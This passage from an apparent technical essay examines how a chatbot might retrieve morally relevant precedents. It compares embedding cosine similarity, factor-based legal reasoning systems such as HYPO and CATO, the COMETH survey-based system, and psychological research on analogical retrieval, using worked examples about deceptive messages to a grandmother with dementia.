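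A failure rate of 21 per cent for swapped roles is high for moral cases, where much depends on who deceives whom. Sometimes the text doesn't mention the people affected. Zhang and colleagues cite a news sentence about a court that "invalidated" the US Defense of Marriage Act. The ruling benefited same-sex couples, but "invalidated" sounds harmful, and a reader has to know what the law did to recognise the benefit.

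The effect can be striking in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity in the SONAR embedding model is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, ran a stricter test on software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One such program approved any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it approved all of them. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the two versions scored 0.96.

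Frias argues that the score mostly measures how much the wording has changed. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace nearly all the words when they restate it. In his data, a reversal shared about 72 per cent of its words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6 per cent. He tested nine configurations of embedding models on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored closer to the original than every restatement did.

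Frias then repeated the comparison with word overlap held equal, and the results improved considerably. The two best configurations ranked a faithful paraphrase above a reversal between 79 and 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The better models therefore do represent negation, but it affects their embeddings much less than wording does, and nobody can hold wording equal in a real store. Frias had only ten pairs for each condition and one person labelling them, so his exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

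B is even further from N than one of Frias's restatements would be, because B describes a different situation rather than the same one in new words.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Frias tested a change of purpose, which may well be harder than negation because no single word marks it. "A message that ends it" and "a message with my new account number" differ in several words, but none of those words is about fraud, and a reader has to work out who will receive the money.

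Several groups have tried to improve the training data. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trains existing models further on sets of three sentences, written by a language model, that contrast a statement with its negation. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) had a language model write up to five hard negatives for each sentence, which are similar sentences with a different meaning, by negating it or changing the person or time. One supposed negative for "Tonight will be long" is "Tonight will not be short", which means nearly the same thing, so training on such examples teaches a model to separate sentences that should be close together. The same approach could produce minimal pairs for moral cases, but someone would have to check them.

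Another possible fix is to tell the model what kind of similarity to look for. Newer models such as Qwen3-Embedding accept a short instruction along with the text, for example "Retrieve semantically similar text". The instruction could be "Retrieve cases in which someone deceives a vulnerable person for that person's benefit", but whoever wrote it would already have decided which features of N matter. A more general instruction, such as "Retrieve cases with the same moral reasons", avoids this but relies on the model having learned what moral reasons are. Results also depend on how the instruction is phrased, which is the main criticism in *One prompt is not enough* (2026).

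### Different stories, same moral label

A search that detected every negation could still miss B. The model would find B only if it placed two dissimilar stories close together because they share a reason.

Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, ran an early test of nearest-neighbour voting on moral texts. They embedded short descriptions of behaviour, such as "A man takes drugs on a bus", and predicted the moral category of each from its five nearest neighbours. On a set of 500 descriptions with ten categories, the vote was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. On two smaller sets with five categories each, it was right 52 and 38 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that learned a weight for each number in the embedding did better on all three sets, which suggests that the embeddings contained moral information that the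 unweighted distances didn't reflect. Xie and colleagues found that even this classifier made mistakes because of single words. For example, it classified a description of a man who "cheats his family out of their money" under fairness, when the correct label was loyalty.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that the difficulty is more fundamental and comes from how language models learn meaning. They use labels from moral foundations theory, in which psychologists sort moral concerns into a handful of kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In their data, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled as subversion of authority, though they have almost no content in common. Language models learn what words mean from the words that appear around them,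 so Liu and colleagues argue that a model can label a new situation correctly only if it has seen a similar-sounding one in training.

They compared this task with classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on both tasks and increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on new film reviews rose towards 100 per cent. Accuracy on new situations didn't improve on one of the two moral datasets and improved only slightly on the other.

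They also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to produce moral judgements, and examined their internal representations. In more than nine in ten new situations, the model was more likely to give the judgement from a training example when that example's representation was similar to the new situation's. A model trained on verdicts may therefore behave rather like a nearest-neighbour vote, even though it has no stored cases to search.

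These models are small by 2026 standards, and Liu and colleagues kept only situations with a single moral foundation. The curve may also be flat because people often disagree about which foundation a situation belongs to. If so, no amount of extra data will bring a model close to 100 per cent. People disagree much less about whether a film review is positive.

The labels are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the result to stored cases. A moral foundation is much coarser than the reason that decides a case. Throwing a child out of his own birthday party seems wrong mainly because it's cruel, while hiding a drug habit from one's mother is wrong for some other reason. A good search for precedents probably shouldn't return one of these for the other. Liu and colleagues' result shows that a shared moral label isn't enough to place texts close together, which matters for B, but their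 example doesn't show a search missing a relevant precedent.

Park and colleagues had already tried changing the distances directly. They compared three embedding spaces using about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled with ten moral elements, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations. The first space came from a model as released. For the second, they trained the model further on the tweets without the labels, pairing each tweet's embedding with a slightly altered copy of itself. For the third, they used the labels to choose the pairs. They paired a tweet about harm with another tweet about harm, and the training pushed it away from tweets about care or another foundation.

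Training with labels gave each virtue and vice a recognisable region in the embedding space. Training without labels produced no visible clusters, and the released model's space was much less clearly divided than the labelled one. In the labelled space, the average cosine similarity between two tweets about care was 0.81, compared with 0.05 between a tweet about care and one about cheating. These averages come from the tweets used in training, so they probably overstate the separation.

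The study shows that closeness in an embedding space depends on which pairs the developers train on. They can choose pairs that share a moral feature instead of a topic. This might work for N, because an annotator could plausibly label N and B as care and A as cheating, and training on such labels would move N towards B. But the man who poses as a doctor so that his stubborn uncle takes his tablets is also acting out of care. What matters there is whether the uncle can make his own decisions, and no moral foundation covers that.

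Labelling by verdict would be worse, because it would place requests close together even when people had refused them for unrelated reasons. The training would need pairs of cases that people had judged to share a *reason*, and collecting thousands of those pairs would mean doing by hand much of the work that the embedding was supposed to save.

The models may already contain some of this information. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open language models. Each classifier learned to distinguish sentences about one moral foundation from neutral sentences, which gave a direction in the model's space. The six directions were distinct but somewhat related, with an average cosine of roughly 0.25 between them. An ordinary cosine between two texts adds up the contributions from every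 direction, so the few moral ones can easily be outweighed by those for topic and style. A search could give the moral directions extra weight. However, each classifier was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, and distinguishing a moral sentence from a neutral one is far easier than distinguishing A's reasons from N's.

### How many sets of cases fit in the space

Another objection is that an embedding may contain too few numbers. When a search retrieves *k* cases from a store of *n*, there are C(*n*, *k*) ("*n* choose *k*") possible sets of *k* cases. Any of these sets might be the right one for a new prompt, because a reason can connect cases that nobody had connected before. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if the embedding has too few numbers, some of these sets can't be returned for any prompt.

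The proof is short. Scale every embedding to length 1, and suppose that every set of *k* cases has some query that returns it, with each case in the set scoring at least 2γ above each case outside it. Take two different sets. One contains a case *i* that the other lacks, and the other contains a case *j* that the first lacks. The query for one set must rank *i* above *j* by 2γ, and the query for the other must do the reverse, which forces the two queries to be at least 2γ apart. One can therefore put a ball of radius γ around every query without any two balls overlapping. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, where *d* is the length of the list, the larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of them. So:

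*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

This theorem is not much of an obstacle for a store of cases of any likely size. With γ = 0.1, a store of 10,000 cases and a window of ten, the formula requires at least 33 numbers per case, and real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. The limit becomes serious only for very large windows. With a million cases and a window of 1,000, the minimum is 3,296, not far below the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in common use.

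Weller and colleagues also found that real models need more dimensions than the formula suggests, and built a test called LIMIT to show it. The test contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and what they like. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two people are correct. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20 per cent of the correct people in their first 100 results. With only 46 people in the collection, the best models still put fewer than 60 per cent of the correct ones in the first two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 descriptions together with the questions, answered every question correctly.

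BM25, an old method that counts matching words, nearly solved LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the smaller version fell by 89 per cent and that of a Qwen3 embedding model fell by 39 per cent. Embeddings can match different words with similar meanings to some extent, and people rarely describe similar situations in the same words, so BM25's success on LIMIT isn't a reason to go back to it.

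But the length of the list doesn't seem to be why the models fail on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per description are enough for the 46-person version if a computer adjusts the numbers directly to fit the answers, and the models that failed used far more. Bangachev and colleagues later proved that a length proportional to *k* · log(*n*/*k*) is enough to separate every set of *k* items in a store of *n* about as clearly as any length could. Because of the logarithm, this length grows very slowly as the store grows.

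If the embedding space has enough room, retrieval failures must have another cause. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the step that embeds a new query. They embedded the documents from 20 retrieval datasets with DistilBERT or Qwen3-Embedding-4B and kept those embeddings fixed. They then used the correct answers to calculate the best possible position for each query. A search from these positions would find at least 95 per cent of the right documents on nearly every dataset. When the models positioned the queries from their text, they rarely found more than half of the right documents and often found less than a quarter.

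In a space with hundreds of dimensions, one can find a position close to almost any small set of points, even random ones, so the 95 per cent result doesn't show that the documents' positions reflect their content. It does show that N could almost certainly be placed where B would be its nearest neighbour, but the model would have to compute that position from N's text, without being given the answer.

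The Qwen model did much worse on new queries than on those it had trained on. On BRIGHT, a benchmark in which the right document often shares few words with the query, it found 98 per cent of the right documents for the training queries and 25 per cent for new ones. On LIMIT the figures were 100 and 7 per cent, although the model had seen every correct document during training. A model that keeps a separate embedding for each word or part of a word, instead of one for the whole text, found 99.8 per cent on new LIMIT queries. That design lets the search match individual words, which is what LIMIT requires, so it may not help with B.

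Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task to show how hard retrieval can be. The right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing a single word can call for completely different documents. A small neural network could place every query perfectly, but any method that learns from averages over the training data, as ordinary training roughly does, would need an exponentially growing number of steps to do better than chance. Moral features can also reverse a verdict, as the new account number does in the grandmother's case, but if McKeever and Ridge are right, they do so in much more regular ways.

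## Matching by named factors

A program can also compare cases by features that people have named in advance. Researchers in AI and law have built such programs since the 1980s, partly because legal cases that belong together often look nothing alike. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of decisions in which a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car, because each had a danger that nobody could see. Researchers also compare a dispute over who owned a baseball with cases in which somebody was chasing a fox, wild ducks, a shoal of pilchards or a whale, which a search by topic would be unlikely to find.

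### Dimensions in HYPO

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. It covered US trade-secrets law, where a typical plaintiff is a company that accuses a competitor of taking its secret. HYPO had 33 cases and 13 *dimensions*, which are aspects of a case that can favour one side or the other to varying degrees. One dimension is the number of outsiders the company told. The company's claim is strongest if it told nobody, and each disclosure weakens it. Some dimensions have only a few positions. The dimension for security measures has eight, and the one for bribing an employee has one, because a bribe helps the company's claim but the absence of a bribe favours neither side.

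Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, describe how HYPO searches its stored cases. HYPO checks a new case against each dimension and lists the dimensions that apply. It also lists *near misses*, dimensions for which only some of the conditions hold. Then it collects every stored case that shares at least one dimension with the new case and orders these cases by overlap.

HYPO orders stored cases by which dimensions they share with the new case, not by how many. If *D*(*c*) is the set of dimensions that stored case *c* shares with the new case, then *c* ranks above another stored case *c*′ only when *D*(*c*′) is a proper subset of *D*(*c*). In one of HYPO's examples, the precedent *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the new case and *Automated Systems* shares two. Neither set contains the other, so HYPO ranks neither precedent above the other. Counting dimensions would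 put *Space Aero* first, but it would treat every dimension as equally important. *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) explains that HYPO puts off assigning weights for as long as possible. Some precedents therefore stay unranked, which seems better than ranking them with made-up weights.

Ashley and Rissland illustrate the method with a real dispute over a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, which the plaintiff had sold to five shops. HYPO's closest cases included two that companies had lost after telling outsiders their secrets. The court had relied on one of these, *Midland-Ross*, in its opinion. This overlap is encouraging, but it comes from only one dispute.

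The near misses may be the more useful part for a store of moral cases. In *Data General*, the company won even though it had told its secret to 6,000 people, who had agreed to keep it. Nobody had agreed to secrecy in the power-pack dispute, so HYPO marked *Data General* as a near miss, a case that would become the closest if that one fact were different. A chatbot could use a near miss to decide what to ask the user before it answers.

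HYPO had too few cases for a nearest-neighbour vote to work. Bench-Capon notes that statistical methods would have needed hundreds or even thousands of cases, and a typical case in HYPO used only four or five of the 13 dimensions.

### Factors and general concerns in CATO

After moving to Pittsburgh, Ashley built CATO with Vincent Aleven to teach law students to reason with precedents. CATO had 148 cases and replaced the dimensions with 26 *factors*. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side. For example, HYPO's eight positions for security measures become two factors. "Security measures" covers seven of the positions and favours the company, while "no security measures" covers the other and favours the competitor. Representing each case as a set of factors makes cases easy to compare, but whoever defines the factors has to decide in advance where a dimension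 stops helping one side.

Holists about reasons would object to fixing which side each factor favours, since impaired judgement counts against the request in A and for the one in N. CATO's format can represent this only with two factors, such as "exploits someone with impaired judgement" and "protects someone with impaired judgement".

CATO also links its specific factors to more general ones, and through them to five legal issues. For example, a competitor's use of deception supports the general factor "questionable means", while evidence that the competitor worked out the secret by taking the product apart counts against it. Two cases can therefore share a general concern even if they share no specific factor. But Bench-Capon thinks there may be no general way to tell whether "questionable means" applies when a competitor used deception and also took the product apart.

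Aleven (2003) argues in *Using background knowledge in case-based legal reasoning* that lawyers use this middle level of knowledge to judge whether a precedent is relevant at all. According to Rissland and colleagues, his methods for selecting the most relevant cases were also useful for predicting case outcomes.

### When a precedent controls a new case

HYPO's ordering shows which stored cases are closest, but the closest case may still be a poor guide. John Horty proposed a stricter test based on *a fortiori* reasoning, which means that if a verdict was right in one case, it must be right in another where the reasons for it are at least as strong. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, summarise it. Let *p* be a stored case and *n* a new one. For(*p*) is the set of factors in *p* that favour *p*'s verdict, and Against(*p*) is the set of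 factors in *p* that oppose it. For(*n*) and Against(*n*) are the factors in *n* that favour and oppose that same verdict. Then *p* controls *n* when:

For(*p*) ⊆ For(*n*) and Against(*n*) ⊆ Against(*p*)

In words, the new case has every factor that supported the old verdict, and it has no opposing factor that the old case lacked.

The test uses no weights, so Kagan's objection to adding up reasons doesn't touch it. It requires only that each factor never changes sides.

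Two precedents with opposite verdicts can both control the same new case only if the store is already inconsistent. Suppose the verdict in *p* is "help", the verdict in *q* is "refuse", and both control *n*. Then *n* has every helping factor in *p*, and *q* has every helping factor in *n*, so *q* has every helping factor in *p*. By the same steps, *p* has every refusing factor in *q*. So *p* controls *q*, and the verdict in *q* is wrong by the store's own standard. Real stores will contain such conflicts, so Rotolo and colleagues use a logic that can still draw conclusions from an inconsistent store, or from one in which nobody knows which side some features favour.

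The price of this strictness is that the test often gives no answer. Suppose the list contains *P* factors that favour a verdict and *Q* that oppose it, and a precedent has *a* of the first kind and *b* of the second. The new case must have the *a* supporting factors and must lack the *Q* − *b* opposing factors that the precedent lacked. It is free to have or lack the rest. The precedent therefore controls this share of all possible combinations:

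2^(*P* − *a* + *b*) / 2^(*P* + *Q*) = 2^(*b* − *a* − *Q*)

CATO has 13 factors for each side. A precedent with three factors for its verdict and two against controls one in every 16,384 possible combinations of factors. Real cases have only a few factors each, so a match is much more likely than that, but a store would still need many precedents to cover most new prompts.

A precedent applies to more new cases if the people who judged it said which factors were enough for the verdict. A new case then needs to share only those supporting factors and have no opposing factors that the precedent lacked. Horty calls this version the *reason model*. The wider application is a practical reason for developers to collect explanations along with verdicts.

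The test can also be used outside law. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues treat the training examples of machine-learning systems as decided cases and apply the theory to several datasets with their own software. They find that the theory suits some kinds of data better than others.

### The grandmother's case in factors

The table encodes N, the message that ends the grandmother's online romance, and the stored cases A (the father's house, "refuse") and B (the drunk friend, "help"). Many other choices of factors are possible.

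| Factor | Favours | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is protecting someone with impaired judgement from serious harm | help | yes | no | yes |
| User gains nothing | help | yes | no | yes |
| Message deceives its recipient | refuse | yes | yes | yes |
| User is exploiting someone with impaired judgement | refuse | no | yes | no |
| User profits at the recipient's expense | refuse | no | yes | no |

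N shares three factors with B and only one, the deception, with A. B also has the deception, so HYPO's ordering puts B above A. B also controls N, because N has both factors that supported helping the drunk friend, and the only factor against helping with N was present in B too. A doesn't control N, because N lacks two of the three factors that supported refusing A. The system therefore helps with N.

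The same table resolves two cases that embeddings handled poorly. The first is D, the note reminding a grandmother not to give out her card number, which embeddings gave a vote on N although it involves no deception. In the table, D doesn't control N, because the deception in N is an opposing factor that D lacked. The second is the fraudulent version of N, in which the message gives the grandmother a new account number for her payments. It has all three refusing factors and neither of the helping ones, so A controls it and the system refuses, even though its wording is almost identical to N's.

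Suppose we add a sixth factor, "user poses as someone else", which favours "refuse". N and A have it, and B doesn't. N still shares three factors with B but now shares two with A, and one of those two is missing from B. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so HYPO's ordering no longer puts B above A. B also no longer controls N, because N has an opposing factor that B lacked. A still doesn't control N, so the stored cases no longer determine the outcome for N.

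Whether the system helps the grandchild therefore depends on one row of the table. The method doesn't determine whether that row belongs there but, unlike a cosine similarity of 0.82, it shows people exactly what they disagree about.

Another stored case could restore the first result. Suppose people had approved a request to pose as a confused patient's sister and text him to come back from a busy road. That case has the same four factors as N and would control it.

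A second way is to use a CATO-style hierarchy of factors. If "posing as someone else" and "telling a lie" both come under the general factor "deception", N and B match again at the general level, and B controls N. But whoever drew up the hierarchy would have decided that posing is no worse than any other lie, which is the point in dispute.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Ashley and Bruce McLaren applied the same approach to ethics in two programs. Truth-Teller compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and explained how they were alike and different. Rissland and colleagues describe its explanations as comparable to those of undergraduates. Since the program received both dilemmas, its results show that named reasons can support a sensible comparison, but not that a program could find the second dilemma by itself.

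SIROCCO, the engineering-ethics program, had to search for its cases and principles. McLaren and Ashley (1999) designed a limited language for describing the cases, so that two people who encoded the same events would produce similar records, and built a web tool to keep the encoding consistent. They also tested how much small changes in a description affected the first stage of the search. This matters because a system that returns different precedents for two fair descriptions of the same events is retrieving cases partly by the encoder's style.

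McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked its case knowledge and with a full-text search program. SIROCCO did better than both at predicting which past cases and principles were relevant. The comparison with full-text search comes closer to testing the main question here than anything in HYPO or CATO, since full-text search depends on shared words. However, engineering ethics is a narrow field with written codes, and people had encoded the cases by hand.

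### Learning the factors from a survey

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to get a computer to find the factors and learn how much they matter. Their system, COMETH, uses 300 short scenarios in which somebody breaks a moral rule, with 50 for each of six *core actions*: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying for self-interest and lying to support someone. They asked 101 recruits, most French or Spanish, to judge 50 scenarios each as "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about 17 judgements.

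In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 per cent of the judgements supported the farmer, 24 per cent were neutral and 18 per cent blamed him.

COMETH first groups the scenarios by using a language model to reduce each one to its main action, such as "to shoot", and applying a standard clustering method to the embeddings of these phrases. The best version scored 0.90 for recovering the six actions, on an index where 1 is a perfect match. Clustering the original scenarios without the language model scored 0.98. Morlat and colleagues point out that their scenarios have fairly uniform wording, so this step has not been tested on prompts like those real users write.

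Within each action, COMETH then groups scenarios by how people judged them. It compares a scenario's distribution of judgements *P* with the average distribution *Q* of an existing group:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*r*) log [*P*(*r*)/*Q*(*r*)], summed over the three judgements *r*

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. A scenario joins the group with the smallest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new group. The farmer's scenario has a divergence of about 0.06 from its group, which has 59 per cent support, 33 per cent neutral and 8 per cent blame. COMETH also merges groups that become too similar, and it ended up with four to six groups for each action.

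These groups can't classify a new scenario, because nobody has judged it yet. So a language model reads the groups and lists five features typical of each, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", without using moral terms. It marks which features each scenario has, and COMETH learns a weight for each feature from the scenarios whose groups are known. To predict a verdict, COMETH scores the scenario against every group and takes the most common judgement in the highest-scoring group. For the farmer, the two highest scores were 1.02 and 0.74, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 38 and 28 per cent. Without the weights, agreement with people was typically two to three times lower.

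Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgement about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when they asked the same language models directly for a verdict. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B.

The 30 per cent average is low partly because Llama often failed to reply in the required form. With one prompt, Llama gave no usable answer on any euthanasia scenario, yet the detailed results show 100 per cent agreement there, so unusable answers seem to have been counted as correct. Subtracting them gives an average of about 30 per cent across the three models, which matches the headline figure, but Llama's own average is then only 16 per cent. Qwen always replied in the required form and agreed with the majority 45 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for COMETH with Qwen. That gain of about 14 points is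 probably a fairer estimate than a doubling.

The gain also varies a lot between actions. These are the averages for Qwen over all the prompts that Morlat and colleagues tried:

| Core action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |
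| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |

COMETH is far better on the first three actions and worse on the other three, including both kinds of lying. Lies may depend more on details that a short list of features leaves out, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

COMETH learned from the judgements of the people whose majority views it had to predict, whereas the direct prompts included no judged examples. A language model that saw a few judged scenarios first might close much of the gap. The features also seem to come from groups that included the scenarios later held out for testing, which would make the test easier than one using entirely new prompts. Each group contains scenarios that people judged in similar proportions, but perhaps for quite different reasons, so scenarios in the same group may not be precedents for one another.

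### Errors and costs of encoding

COMETH's examples show how a program can mislabel a text. For the farmer's scenario, the language model marked "armed attacker" as present, although the stranger is only walking towards a barn. That feature would make the shooting much easier to defend. In another scenario, where a father steals food to feed his starving children, the model marked the food as coming from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria, none of which the scenario mentions.

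If a program gets each factor right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it encodes all 26 of CATO's factors correctly in only about 26 per cent of cases. The a fortiori test is especially sensitive to such errors because one opposing factor marked by mistake is enough to stop a precedent from controlling.

Defenders can reply that errors in named factors are visible. A reviewer can read "armed attacker", check it against the scenario and delete it if it is wrong, but can't do the same with the 412th number of an embedding. That is an advantage if somebody reviews the factors. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley also built SMILE, a program that learned to extract factors from descriptions of legal cases well enough for a second program to predict outcomes and explain them. Today's language models are much stronger than the tools they had, and probably stronger than the models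 in COMETH.

Encoding by hand is more reliable but slow. Ashley and Rissland listed building and maintaining the index first among the method's drawbacks. Thirty years later, Bench-Capon still thought few people would undertake a detailed analysis of thousands of cases.

Rissland and Jody Daniels reduced the encoding work with a program called SPIRE. It searched a small set of encoded cases for the closest precedents, as HYPO did, then gave the texts of those precedents to an ordinary search engine as examples of what to look for in a much larger collection. People had to encode only the small set. A store of moral cases could use the same method, but the second search matches words again, so with B as the example it would probably find more cases about drunk drivers and few about anything else.

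### Missing and badly drawn factors

Even a perfect encoding covers only the listed factors. No row in the table records that the grandmother's dementia is still *early*, so under the original five factors B controls N however well she can still decide for herself. Someone who considers that ability decisive would call the match false, but the output would include no warning.

The usual reply is that the list can grow. If people refuse a request that has the same factors as B, either they have judged inconsistently or there is a difference that the list doesn't name, which somebody can look for and add. CATO's list grew as its builders analysed more cases, and most of the new factors concerned honest and dishonest ways of discovering a secret. This is a good reply for a store that people keep adding to, but it helps less with the first prompt of a new kind. People also have to check all the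 old cases for each new factor.

Factors can also be too coarse. CATO's "secrets disclosed to outsiders" covers the five shops in the power-pack dispute, the 100 outsiders in *Midland-Ross* and the 6,000 people in *Data General*. "Serious harm" in the table could mean a few hundred pounds or everything the grandmother owns. Factors that are too fine cause missed matches. If "poses as a bank" and "poses as a boyfriend" were separate factors, A and N would no longer match on posing. By the formula for the a fortiori test, each added factor that opposes a precedent's verdict and is absent from the precedent halves the share of combinations the precedent controls.

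Bench-Capon reports that some researchers have gone back to dimensions to handle quantities, so that a program can compare 100 disclosures with 6,000. When factors are too specific to match, a hierarchy can restore the match at a more general level. Both methods seem to work, but only where people agree on the direction of a scale or on what belongs under a heading.

The list also fails on C, where the user writes to a bank posing as his grandmother, who has dementia, to raise his own allowance. C plainly belongs with A, but the recipient is the bank and the money is the grandmother's, so "user profits at the recipient's expense" is false of C, and A doesn't control it. Changing the wording to "at someone's expense" fixes this case, but the list would still not record that the user deceives one party and takes the money from another.

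## Matching by relational structure

A description made of *relations* can record facts about C, the letter to the bank, that the list of factors missed: the user deceives the bank, the deception causes a transfer, and the money goes from the grandmother to the user. Two cases then match when their relations correspond, whoever or whatever takes part in them. Psychologists call such a match an *analogy*, and their experiments on how people find analogies in memory help explain why a search for cases like N, the message to the grandmother, might miss B, the text to the drunk friend.

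### The fortress and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would affect neither. Few people think of the solution unaided, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

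Before they tried the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and a large force would set off the mines while a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so they all arrive at once. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, although an army and a ray have almost nothing else in common.

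Students used the story well when the experimenters told them that it might help, without explaining how. In the first experiment, all ten students who read it proposed the converging rays, and none of the ten who read no story did. In a larger experiment, 76 per cent of the 47 students who read the story proposed them, compared with 8 per cent of the 50 who read none.

Without the hint, far fewer students found the solution. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, summarise the results of this series of studies: about 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle unaided, 30 per cent after reading the story, and 75 per cent after reading the story and getting the hint. The story alone helped about 20 people in every 100. The hint helped another 45, who could apply the story but hadn't thought of it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) note that researchers often compare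 groups with and without a hint to study retrieval. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later replicated the effect of the hint.

A story can also lead people to a bad solution. In another version, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested operating on the patient or inserting a tube, compared with 43 per cent of the other students, even though operating is impossible in the puzzle. Gick and Holyoak counted every suggestion, including ones the students later rejected, so this doesn't show that the students thought an operation would work. But a precedent could mislead a relevance judge in a similar way if most of it fits the new case and its solution does not.

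### Karla the hawk

In the fortress experiments, students may have remembered the story and dismissed it as useless. Gentner and her colleagues avoided this problem by asking people only what a new story reminded them of. Thirty students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 short stories. About a week later they read 18 new ones, each resembling one of the originals, and wrote down any original that came to mind.

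In one original story, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Some students later read an analogous story about a country that makes clever computers. A neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles, the country offers to sell the neighbour some computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. Other students read a lookalike, in which an eagle gives a sportsman some feathers in return for a promise of safety, and he later uses them on the bolt that kills her. The lookalike also has a bird, a hunter and feathers, but the gift leads to the bird's death instead of her safety.

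The lookalikes reminded students of the original story 78 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the analogies. The same students then rated how *sound* each match was, meaning how well one story supported conclusions about the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the analogies 4.40 and the lookalikes 2.80.

In a second experiment, 36 students did the reminding task and separate groups did the ratings. The stories in every pair shared simple events, such as an attack or a gift. Some pairs also shared characters and objects, some shared the plot (what causes what), and some shared both.

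| What the two stories share | Original recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Events and characters | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Shared characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, but a shared plot raised it by only three, which could easily be chance. Across the 80 pairs of stories, soundness and recall were almost uncorrelated.

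Gentner and colleagues also tested other explanations for why lookalikes reminded people of the original stories more often than analogies did. Raters who had both stories in front of them found the analogies more similar, so overall similarity does not seem to explain the result. This fits the view of Gentner and Markman (1997) that people judge ordinary similarity by lining up relations too, at least when they can see both items. The lookalikes might also have suggested a familiar plot, since two stories about warring countries tend to bring the same causes to mind. A third experiment therefore included pairs that shared characters and almost nothing else, such as weak countries next to a strong one, but with competition for tourists in place of a war. These still reminded people of the original more often than the analogies did, by 17 per cent to 7. People had also taken in the plots,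 because in a fourth experiment they could use them to recognise the right match when choosing between candidates.

Other researchers have found a larger role for structure. Gentner and colleagues report that Keith Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh varied the tumour problem and found that surface and structural similarity affected spontaneous recall about equally. In the first hawk experiment, participants recalled 44 per cent of analogies and 25 per cent of stories that shared only events. So people sometimes retrieve a case by its structure, but much less reliably than they recognise a good match once they see it.

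### Aligning the grandmother with the drunk friend

Dedre Gentner's *structure-mapping theory*, from the early 1980s, describes how people compare two situations. It distinguishes three kinds of content. An *attribute* belongs to one thing, as when a person is drunk. A *relation* connects things, as when X deceives Y. A *higher-order relation* connects relations, as when X's deceiving Y prevents Y from coming to harm. A good mapping between two cases pairs each person or thing in one with at most one in the other, and matches connected relations in preference to isolated ones.

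N and B can be aligned in four steps:

1. **Describe.** In N, the user deceives the grandmother, which prevents her from paying the man, and paying him would harm her. In B, the user deceives the friend, which prevents him from driving, and driving would harm him.
2. **Match the relations.** Both cases contain "deceives". The user in N therefore corresponds to the user in B, and the grandmother to the friend.
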